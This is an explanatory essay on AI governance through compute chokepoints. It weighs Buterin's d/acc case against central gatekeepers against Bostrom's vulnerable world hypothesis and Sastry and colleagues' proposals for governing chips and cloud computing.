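# The case against chokepoints and trusted intermediaries in AI governance

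## What the chokepoints and gatekeepers of AI are

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many of its proposals depend on chokepoints, which are stages that many actors must pass through but few control. Whoever controls a chokepoint can monitor the others or shut them out. Advanced chip factories are the usual example, and cloud providers, licensing authorities and the leading AI companies hold similar positions. A firm or state agency in such a position is a trusted intermediary, because everyone who depends on it has to rely on its honesty and competence. If it can also refuse access, it is a gatekeeper.

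The dispute is about how much to rely on these holders for safety. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, need vast amounts of compute, the processing power that specialized chips supply, mostly in large data centers. Only a few organizations control the supply of those chips, and some people who fear an AI catastrophe want governments to use that control to slow AI development. Others think doing so would itself be dangerous. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, named this more sceptical view defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, and set out a programme for it.

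### From the lithography machine to the user

An advanced AI chip begins in a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. Developing them took ASML 17 years and more than €6 billion, according to its product page, *EUV lithography systems*. Chipmakers use EUV for the most intricate layers of their advanced chips and older machines for the rest. The machines are few. In 2025 ASML sold 300 new lithography systems, including both EUV and older types.

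ASML, the best-known chokepoint, itself depends on some 5,100 suppliers. Its machines contain magnets that need rare earth elements, which makes the supply of those elements another possible chokepoint. China restricted exports of some of them in 2025, then suspended the restrictions until November 10, 2026 as part of a trade agreement with the United States. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, records no material effect on customers.

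The machines go to a handful of chipmakers. The most important for AI is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC held 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). Samsung had 6% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5%. TSMC's share was 65% in the second quarter of 2024, so the market has become more concentrated during the AI boom. Another research firm, TrendForce, has a figure for the second quarter of 2026 that is within a point of Counterpoint's, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

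TSMC's share depends on which companies are counted. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to take 44% in 2026 of a wider market that includes companies manufacturing their own chips. All these figures cover processors for phones and cars as well as data centers, so none of them measures TSMC's share of AI chips, which is probably higher because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all buy from its advanced lines. TSMC does face some competition in the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest, "2-nanometre" generation to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. Those were processors for laptops and phones, though, and a rival that can make a good phone chip still has to win the large AI orders.

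A finished processor is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also joins the memory and processor into one package, using a process called CoWoS. CoWoS capacity has been scarce enough to limit how many AI chips reach buyers. Zeng gives a capacity target of 125,000 wafers a month for CoWoS, compared with 165,000 for TSMC's 3-nanometre production.

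Nvidia designs and sells AI chips, and it is by far the largest firm in that business. AMD competes with it directly, while Broadcom helps large customers such as Google design chips for their own use. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to one of the others usually still gets chips made in the same factory in Taiwan.

Most chips end up in data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud providers, rent out computing by the hour, and smaller companies specialize in renting out AI chips. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on this hardware and then sell users access to the models over the internet. Some firms operate at several stages. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and builds frontier models, so an AI company may rent computers from Google while competing with it.

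What a holder can do differs a good deal from stage to stage.

| Stage | Firms that matter | What they can see | What they can refuse | Can they switch it off later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Where each machine stands | Sale, spare parts, upgrades | Reportedly yes |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind | The design and number of chips ordered | Production | No |
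| Memory and packaging | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; TSMC | Size of orders | Supply | No |
| Chip design and sale | Nvidia, with AMD and Broadcom behind | The first buyer, not always the last | Sale, technical support | Not ordinarily |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and some specialists | The customer and how much computing it uses | An account | Yes |
| AI company | A handful at the frontier | Users' requests and the model's answers | An account, or a type of request | Yes, while it hosts the model |

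In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that ASML had assured officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China attacked the island. TNW (2024) reports that ASML gave this assurance to the Dutch government. Heise's *In case China invades Taiwan* reports that it went to the American government, and adds that TSMC can shut the machines down too. ASML declined to comment. The mechanism is plausible, because the machines need constant maintenance and software updates. Even without a remote switch, ASML could do a lot of damage by withholding service. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, and customers pay that because they cannot easily do the work themselves.

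Companies at the early stages have strong but imprecise control. ASML can keep a country from making the most advanced chips at scale, but it can't know what models will be trained on chips made with its machines. An AI company has more precise control, because it can read individual requests and cut off a single customer within hours, but only for models it runs itself.

### Physical inputs, permission and access

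These positions involve three kinds of control, which people tend to confuse. The first is control over a physical input, which works by withholding machines, chips or computing time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the input authorities can best detect, count and withhold, because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Governments already use this kind of control through export controls, which legally limit sales of chips, chip-making equipment or computing services to named countries or buyers.

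An authority can control AI by requiring permission, without controlling any physical object. A licensing regime, for example, forbids companies to build or release certain models until an authority agrees. Many rules don't go that far. California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to train to take safety-testing measures before release, as Buterin (2025) recounts in *d/acc*. It would also have made developers liable for harm if they took too little care. But it was a safety rule rather than a gate, because it did not give an official the power to approve or reject each model.

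Control over access is the everyday kind, and private firms exercise most of it. An AI company decides who may open an account, which countries it serves and what its model will refuse to do. The company keeps this control only while the model stays on computers it owns or rents. If it releases the model as open-weight, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, and the company cannot take the copies back.

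These kinds overlap in practice. An export licence is a permission attached to a physical input. Since January 2025 the Netherlands has required one for additional chip-making equipment, mainly certain measuring and inspection systems, and in November 2025 the European Union extended some Dutch licence requirements to all its members. A cloud provider that screens customers on a government's orders is controlling access through an input that is subject to someone else's permission. It helps to ask which kind of control someone means by "controlling compute", because a rule that works on shipments of chips may do nothing about a file on the internet.

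### Watching and excluding

ASML and TSMC became instruments of state power without anyone planning it. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain how such instruments arise. They describe the world economy as networks of nodes (banks, servers, firms) and the ties between them. New members tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Some services also become more useful as more people join, and central firms learn faster because more business passes through them. Over time, a few nodes become hubs that everyone else finds very hard to avoid.

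Their main example from finance is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s, the large New York bank that later became Citibank was promoting its own messaging system. Its competitors in Europe and the United States worried about depending on it, so a group of banks built SWIFT as a cooperative. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year through it. The banks had unintentionally built a hub that governments could use.

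A government with authority over a hub can use it to watch and to exclude. It watches by making the hub hand over information about whoever passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can see everyone else. It excludes by making the hub cut someone off, and they reserve the term "chokepoint effect" for this. To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the order. In finance, the United States and its allies had both, so they could watch and exclude as long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, the United States could require companies to provide information, but it had no institutions for demanding that they cut other countries off.

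Farrell and Newman use these two histories to test whether their theory is plausible, and their detailed cases do not include AI chips. The theory still fits the chip supply chain fairly well, including its warning about hubs that lie in several jurisdictions. ASML is subject to Dutch law, TSMC to Taiwanese law and Nvidia to American law, so no single government controls the whole chain. Washington has to persuade or pressure the others, which does not always work. In November 2026 the Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act, an American bill to tighten export rules on chip-making equipment, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

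### Why "trusted" can mean "vulnerable to"

A similar worry arose in computer security long before anyone tried to govern AI through chips. Designers of secure systems often add a "trusted third party" to handle a problem they cannot solve with mathematics. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, objects in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001) that this only moves the weakness elsewhere. He takes up a suggestion from other researchers to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", which makes the weakness explicit.

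Szabo had helped build such a party, a certificate authority. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to whoever it appears to belong to. The authority was by far the most expensive part of the arrangement. The encryption software cost users a few dollars at most, while Verisign, the best-known authority, charged several hundred for a certificate. Szabo's complaint centres on such costs. Users' dependence on the authority also gave it power. The designers had added it to check identities, but it became a gatekeeper, because a party that every user of a system must trust ends up deciding who may use the system.

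Szabo grants that no security protocol is free of trust in third parties, and that institutions like Visa are valuable because they let strangers deal with each other. He advises finding every point of trust, working out its costs and risks, and reducing it where possible. One way is to split a task among several parties so that the system still works even if some of them fail or cheat. Another is to let users verify remotely which program a server is running.

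*Credible Neutrality* (Buterin, 2020) offers a standard for judging the rules that gatekeepers apply. A mechanism is credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design alone that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. It must be fair, and a large and diverse group of people, including those who distrust the operator, must be able to see that it is. Export controls that single out countries and buyers fail this test by design, and so does a company's private judgment about which customers are safe, even if that judgment is sensible.

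### A shared fear, and a disagreement about gatekeepers

The d/acc programme grows out of this tradition. Buterin describes it as speeding up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, without handing more power to central authorities. The aim is protection that does not depend on good people being in charge. The d stands for "defensive", "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential", the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. Examples include wastewater monitoring that detects a pandemic early and vaccines that any modern clinic could make from published instructions.

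Buterin and many of those who want strong gatekeepers take seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. They disagree about how much time there is and who poses the greatest danger. The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people working on AI safety, who thought human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, too soon to rely on better defences alone. People who mainly fear a reckless company or a terrorist want fewer people to have the technology and someone to control access to it, but those who mainly fear the government, army or company that would control access think this increases the danger. Buterin leans toward the latter fear. He expects militaries to be the most likely culprits in a catastrophe, and safety laws would exempt them by default.

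Both camps qualify their positions. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute, and Buterin would accept an emergency brake on the world's AI hardware if persuaded that legal liability was too weak. Much of the disagreement is about which gatekeepers, if any, people could accept being vulnerable to, and for how long.

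## The d/acc argument against central gatekeepers

In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. It gave almost no reasons and backed down within days when most of the staff threatened to leave. The board's job was to restrain a company that might build something dangerous. Buterin (2023) took the affair as a warning in *My techno-optimism*, published ten days after the dismissal. He saw "far too many plans to save the world" that give a few people extreme power, exercised in secret, in the hope that they use it well.

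He had bigger plans than OpenAI's in mind. One is a multinational consortium that would build superintelligent AI on everyone's behalf, which he thinks would naturally turn into a minimal world government. Another is the "pivotal act", in which an AI does one thing, once, that rearranges the world so that humans stay in charge afterwards. Buterin extended his case against such plans in January 2025 and again that December, in an essay called *Balance of power*. He never sets it out as a formal argument, but put together from the three essays it runs roughly like this:

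1. Distance and limited attention used to cap the harm a central power could do, and AI removes both limits.
2. The centre is often where the danger comes from.
3. Safety rules exempt militaries by default, and a military is the likeliest cause of an AI catastrophe.
4. Rules written for today's AI fit worse as the technology changes.
5. People do not trust any particular company, government or international body with a monopoly on advanced AI.

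Plans for AI safety should not depend on a small group having exclusive control. Protections should work no matter who is in charge, and any limits still needed should bind everyone equally.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because all five premises concern what is wrong with a powerful centre, and a person could accept every one and still think the alternative is worse. Buterin knows this, and a good part of his writing is about what could go wrong without a centre.

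### When the emperor was far away

*My techno-optimism* cites the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" to describe the practical limits on even a despotic ruler. Emperors could not watch everybody, and they had to act through local officials, who diluted their orders. As a result, some places stayed fairly free, and a defeated opposition could hide there and regroup. Buterin admits that local bullies benefited too, but these constraints still limited how bad a government could get.

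Buterin thinks the totalitarian empires of the 1940s arose partly because modern transport had made distance less of a limit on central power. AI may now weaken a second limit, the amount of attention it takes to control people. In 2023 OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, hold down a whole country. Some governments already let a protest go ahead, identify the participants from surveillance data, and go after them quietly later. Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A robot army would remove that check. Buterin credits past refusals with preventing nuclear wars and opening the Berlin Wall.

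A chokepoint gives whoever controls it more power than it did ten years ago, because AI can now do monitoring that used to require paying people to read the information a hub handed over. An AI company or cloud provider that could once have inspected a sample of its customers can now inspect all of them.

The premise is a forecast, though, and the evidence for it comes from state surveillance, which rarely depends on controlling chips or licensing models. A dictator can buy or build surveillance tools whether or not anyone controls access to frontier AI. The premise is therefore a good reason to fear a bad gatekeeper, but a weaker reason to think that removing gatekeepers would keep dictators from getting these tools.

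### Covid as a test case

In 2025 Buterin wrote that the centre "is often itself the source of risk". He gave three examples, all from the Covid pandemic, and some are stronger than others.

The most dramatic example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous, usually to study how that could happen. Several major governments funded such work, and Buterin writes that it "may have been" the source of the Covid pandemic. He is right to hedge, because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of Covid, and nobody has proved either a laboratory leak or a natural jump from animals. Even a proven leak would be an odd argument against gatekeepers. Governments would have funded the research behind the pandemic, but the obvious way to prevent another would be tighter control over who may do these experiments.

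His complaint about the World Health Organization holds up better. The WHO announced in March 2020 that Covid was not airborne, and did not plainly say that it was until December 2021. People still argue over how much of that delay was reasonable caution. Many national agencies followed the WHO, so its mistake spread widely. But the WHO could not stop anyone from disagreeing, and Japan was already warning its public about closed, crowded spaces in early 2020. In the terms used here, the WHO was a trusted intermediary and not a gatekeeper, and its error did less damage because countries could ignore its advice.

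Buterin also blames coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates for a political backlash that may last for decades. The backlash was real, but it is disputed how much of it the mandates caused and whether the mandates saved more lives than the backlash will end up taking. In 2026 it is too early to tell whether the backlash will last that long. The same governments also paid for vaccines in advance and got them unusually fast, which counts in their favor.

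Buterin's 2023 essay had already given a better example when it criticized regulators for delays in approving Covid tests and vaccines. Those regulators were gatekeepers, because people had no legal way to get the products without their approval. These examples show that a centre can do serious harm, which few supporters of gatekeeping would deny. To show that it is "often" the source of the risk, Buterin would need to count cases, including those where central action worked, and he doesn't.

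### The military exemption

Militaries worry Vitalik Buterin more than any other central actor. He thinks the last half-century of biosecurity shows that they will do frightening things and easily make mistakes, and he notes how fast they are adopting AI in Ukraine and Gaza. He expects AI safety laws to exempt both militaries and the companies that work closely with them.

The claim about exemptions is easy to confirm. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The history of biological weapons also gives Buterin some support. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them but secretly continued a large programme. Anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people.

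The claim that militaries are the *likeliest* cause of an AI catastrophe is much harder to support. Buterin gives no estimate, and private companies build the most capable models. But an army that wants a frontier model will probably get it from one of those companies, so the dangers from militaries and companies overlap.

The exemption is also a problem for nearly any law, and Buterin concedes that legal liability, the kind of regulation he prefers, would not apply to militaries either. Controlling a physical input might work better, since an army without chips cannot train a model whatever its legal status, but only if the army's own government doesn't control the supply. This is partly why the emergency brake he would accept has to stop all industrial AI hardware or none of it.

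### Rules that fit the present too well

Buterin thinks most regulation is overfitted, like a statistical model that matches its original data so closely that it does badly on new data. He had defended California's SB-1047 against the charge that it threatened open-source AI, but later decided that the bill had a larger flaw. It identified dangerous models by training cost, with a threshold of $100 million, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. He makes the same criticism of central planning in general, which he says often becomes less effective as circumstances move away from the plan.

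But he makes an exception for hardware. AI quality has depended heavily on compute through several generations, so he expects limits on industrial-scale hardware to remain effective as methods change. This is awkward for the wider argument, because chokepoints are strongest in hardware. If he is right, overfitting is a much stronger reason to distrust laws that try to define a dangerous model than to distrust control over chips.

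### The nine polls

To find out whether people would trust anyone with a monopoly on AI, Buterin asked social media users whether they would rather see one entity monopolize highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. He ran a separate poll for each of three possible monopolists (a corporation, a government and a multinational body) on each of three platforms. *My techno-optimism* reports that a majority chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The result surprised Buterin. In his newsletter *Import AI 351*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023) called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal".

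It is fair to call Buterin's polls unscientific. He acknowledges that each was small, and he relies on how uniform the results were. The chance of all nine favouring delay would be 1 in 512 if the polls were independent and opinion were evenly split, but the polls were not independent. The respondents had chosen to follow a co-founder of Ethereum, or had come across his posts, and then chosen to vote. Many of them belong to a community that formed around distrust of banks and other central intermediaries. Repeating the question among such people mostly measures the same bias again, and a larger sample of them would not remove it.

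The wording is a problem too. Voters could pick a monopoly or a delay, but not an open race or a group of licensed companies under public supervision. Most licensing proposals would produce something closer to the supervised group than to a monopoly. Someone would also have to enforce the ten-year delay, and a body able to stop every AI project in the world for a decade would need at least as much power as the monopolists the voters rejected. Buterin went on to wonder whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research, with compulsory open source for whatever remained legal, might be more popular than licensing, but that plan would also need a strong enforcer.

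The polls are decent evidence that people around Buterin dislike an AI monopoly more than they dislike waiting. They are weak evidence of what the general public thinks, or of what anyone would accept once the danger looked immediate.

### Why the leader's advantage may grow

In *Balance of power*, Buterin attributes much of the concentration of power to economies of scale. An organization with twice the resources of another can often make more than twice the progress, so its lead grows. Historically, two things limited this. Large organizations were inefficient because communication was difficult and people worked toward conflicting goals. Knowledge also spread as workers changed jobs, poorer countries caught up through trade, and competitors took products apart to see how they worked.

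He had explained the part of this argument about growth earlier, in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies available compute by 100, because whoever finds it first could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

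Suppose, as a made-up example, that one company has twice the resources of another and both grow by 10% a year. The ratio stays at two to one. If its size lets the larger company grow by 15% instead, the ratio passes three to one after ten years. But if the smaller company can also copy the leader, and copying raises its growth from 10% to 16%, the ratio falls to about 1.8 to one over the same period. The gap widens only if size adds more to the larger company's growth than copying adds to the smaller one's.

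Buterin thinks conditions now favor large organizations, for several reasons. Faster technological progress makes a head start worth more. Automation lets a small group run a huge operation, which makes large organizations easier to coordinate. Companies can also sell the use of a product without handing it over. Someone who bought a machine a century ago could open it up, whereas an AI company's customer receives answers over the internet and never has the model. Ideas still spread quickly, perhaps faster than ever, but control over the technology does not spread with them. The chip industry has recently fit this pattern, with TSMC's share of the foundry market rising by ten percentage points in a little over two years.

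His main remedy is to force more diffusion. He likes the European Union's rule that made USB-C the common charging port, because it makes closed product ecosystems harder to build, and he supports bans on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from taking their knowledge to a rival. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, and encouraging adversarial interoperability, which means building tools that work with a company's product without its permission, such as an alternative app for a social network.

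These remedies need a fairly strong state, because someone has to decide how proprietary a product is before taxing it, and the biggest companies will fight that decision. Buterin objects only to an authority that decides who gets the technology, not to authority in general. If the technology is dangerous, forced diffusion also puts it in more people's hands, and he relies on better defences to make that risk tolerable.

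### What Buterin concedes

A popular alternative to central control is "polytheistic" AI, in which many people and companies develop many AIs so that none becomes far stronger than the rest. Buterin finds the idea interesting but, given what happened in Ethereum, thinks it would probably be unstable.

Ethereum runs on thousands of computers that check each other's work. Their operators can choose among several independently written programs, called clients, that follow the same rules. If most of the network uses one client, a bug in it can make the whole system fail, however many people are running it. The share of one client, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45% by late 2023. Buterin attributes this to a deliberate effort by the community, which saw the danger and spread operators across other clients, rather than to the market alone. The community has also worked against large pools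 of investors for the same reason.

That case was easy in some respects, because the clients were open source and interchangeable by design, and operators shared an interest in keeping the network alive. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, compete for customers. If a community committed to decentralization had to work this hard to get one program below half, there is little reason to expect rival AI companies to stay balanced without help. Buterin adds that many ordinary markets have proved to be natural monopolies. An AI that can improve itself might pull ahead very fast, and once AIs are more powerful than humans, he sees no force that could restore the balance. Even if rival superintelligences remained in a stable balance, humans might end up as their pets.

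He also admits that decentralized ways of dealing with harmful activity are socially very hard to build. He drew this conclusion from Gitcoin Grants, a programme he had advised that lets a community direct money to public projects. After a dispute over some of the recipients, he proposed letting people pay to *reduce* a project's funding, and many participants hated the idea. He noted that even quite democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board. This may be his most damaging concession, since the purpose of AI gatekeepers is to stop harmful activity.

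In 2025 Buterin criticized some of his own allies, arguing that many people who work on "decentralized AI" pay too little attention to defence. Where attacking is easier than defending, spreading the technology around leaves a constant risk of catastrophe. Frightened people may then turn to a protector, who takes power and keeps it. Decentralization without defence can therefore lead to the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

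The argument against gatekeepers therefore depends heavily on defensive technology. It is strong if defence can keep up, but if defence can't, Buterin's own reasoning implies disaster or a dictator, and a gatekeeper with limited powers starts to look like the milder option.

### The case against the good company

By late 2026, Buterin was concerned that a well-meaning company could become a gatekeeper. His newest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). This is the idea that employees who think their AI company is being reckless with the world should resign and explain why to governments and the media. Alexander opposes it because he wants to preserve a fallback he calls Plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release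 it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up.

Buterin compares Alexander's plan with a much cruder post by an American technology entrepreneur who wanted his own side to dominate. Alexander's tone is thoughtful and the entrepreneur's is jingoistic, but Buterin thinks the plans are functionally the same. Both assume that powerful AI is dangerous and that their own side is good, and conclude that their side should build it first. In 2025 he had made a similar objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to win a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. If limits are necessary, Buterin would rather they apply equally to everyone.

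Buterin also raises a practical difficulty, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Several laboratories could each decide that they are the responsible one and see the others' plans as a threat, which would lead to an arms race. He also doubts that people outside the winning company's country would have any enforceable claim to the wealth it created. His alternative includes publicly available models, distributed defences and oversight across borders, which would still require some central institution.

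Alexander's position is less eager than this may suggest. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on one. Somebody will be in the lead in that world anyway, and it is not absurd to care who, which counts against Buterin's objection. Buterin himself claims only medium confidence.

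### Others who oppose gatekeepers

People who reject central control of AI do not all share Buterin's reasons. The best-known advocate of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is Guillaume Verdon, who founded the chip company Extropic and posts as "Beff Jezos". He debated Buterin in 2026, and a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* sums up e/acc as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible. Supporters of e/acc object to gatekeepers largely because they slow progress, while Buterin sometimes wants progress to be slower. According to a summary on Coinlive, he said in the debate that he was not against human-level AI but thought it would be safer in eight years than in four.

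Open-source advocates base their case on access to AI models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in the few organizations with full access to the best models. He would regulate harmful uses and leave development open, since nobody can predict every use of a general-purpose model. Buterin shares the worry about concentrated power and often favours open source. But he was willing to defend SB-1047, which put duties on developers before release, and he does not think openness is enough without defence.

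Buterin calls d/acc a pragmatic branch of technology-minded libertarianism, but he is more critical of markets than many libertarians. Libertarians generally object to coercion whatever its purpose, whereas he would accept government intervention now if it prevented a much worse loss of freedom later, at least where changing the culture had failed.

The idea of speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones comes from effective altruism, a movement that includes many of the people who want AI development restricted, and Buterin describes d/acc as partly a rebranding of it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credits him with combining ideas that people often think are in tension. Because of this combination, other opponents of gatekeepers can't rely on d/acc for support. Buterin might, for example, vote for a worldwide halt that bound every laboratory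 and army, which would appal most accelerationists.

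## The argument that chokepoints are the best available levers

The d/acc programme relies on defences that keep pace with new dangers. Supporters of chokepoints want a plan in case defences fall behind. They argue that governments would then have to keep the dangerous technology away from most people, which for AI means controlling something physical or requiring permission before a model spreads.

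### If mass destruction were easy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

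In his main example, Bostrom changes one fact about physics. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapon. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would work it out. If governments banned physics research, students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries after losing a few cities, and use informants and constant surveillance to enforce the ban.

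Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

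Much of the worry about small groups is about how risk grows with the number of people able to cause a disaster. If *n* people have the means to cause one, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of one in a million, the yearly chance is about 0.1% for a thousand such people and about 63% for a million. Controlling access keeps *n* small, while better defences are meant to make each attempt less harmful without changing *n*.

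Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also accepts that preventing access is not the only defence, because a vulnerability can close if protective technology arrives. For limited protection, he suggests measures such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA for customers, so that people don't buy their own machines. This would be a chokepoint much like an AI company that hosts its model. He thinks protection against *every* possible black ball would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which is close to what Buterin fears most.

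Bostrom also describes a vulnerability in which powerful actors have both the means and the incentive to cause devastation, as they would if a nuclear first strike were safe for the attacker. Keeping technology from small groups does not address this vulnerability. So while his argument supports using chokepoints against terrorists, it also gives some support to Buterin's worry about militaries.

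### Why chips rather than code

A frontier model is hard to make but easy to copy. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips, whereas a few dozen may be enough to run a copy. Controls therefore have to apply early in the process, which is why Sastry and colleagues choose compute. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

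*Detectability* comes from size. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. The largest clusters are now far bigger. A company needs a large site, a power connection and permits to build one, and it is usually visible in satellite images. But some data centers may be underground or inside other industrial buildings, and satellite images don't show whether a visible one is training a model or storing photographs.

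*Excludability* means that someone can keep others from using a resource. Whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access, and a chip busy with one person's calculation can't run another's. Information is harder to withhold. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

*Quantifiability* allows a rule to have a threshold. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At 30% of its peak of about 990 trillion operations a second, an H100 chip does about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so reaching the threshold in that time takes some 43,000 chips. At the rental price that Sastry and colleagues use, $5.60 an hour per chip, the run would cost over $500 million. No student or small company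 would reach the threshold by accident. Nobody could write a similar rule for talent, because there is no agreed way to count it.

Because the supply chain is concentrated, a government has few companies to deal with. EUV lithography machines have one manufacturer, while the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules among countries, each have between 6 and 59. AI chips for data centers also made up less than 1% of advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022, so a rule could cover them and leave nearly all other computers unaffected.

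Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, another physical input that is slow and expensive to turn into something dangerous. Governments have tracked uranium for decades with inspections, serial numbers and export controls. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and no terrorist has used one. But the comparison has weaknesses, several of which Sastry and colleagues point out. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them the way they detect uranium. The nuclear rules also took decades to build, often in response to crises. Most seriously, anyone who obtains a model's trained parameters has the model, whereas someone who obtains a bomb's design must still build the bomb. Tracking chips can therefore control who makes a frontier model, but it is much less effective once the parameters are public or stolen.

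### Watching, allocating and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues argue that control over compute can give governments three capacities, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement. They describe a dozen possible policies but disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and how. Chipmakers and resellers could report each transfer of an AI chip to an international register, much as a land registry records who owns a house. Cloud companies could report very large computing jobs. Visibility could also calm rivals. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure for more American missiles, and countries might make the same mistake about each other's AI projects if they can't see them.

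Allocation means influencing who gets compute, for what and how fast. The mildest version is a subsidy, such as free computing for research on vaccines or cyberdefence, which Buterin would probably welcome. A much stronger version is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips and release them gradually. If the reserve's operators judged that AI was moving too quickly for society to adapt, they might fill half of every order and hold back the rest for at least six months. They would have power over an entire technical field, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that societies rarely give anyone such power.

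Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. A cloud company could refuse a customer who had broken the rules. Manufacturers could also build limits into the chips. Chips could communicate at full speed only within a small approved group, which would leave them useful for ordinary jobs but inefficient for training a giant model. Or each chip could need a digital licence that a regulator renewed periodically, and slow down or stop when the licence expired. Another method would require several parties to approve a large training run together. Sastry and colleagues call these chip-based methods highly speculative and warn that hackers could turn a remote off switch against its owners.

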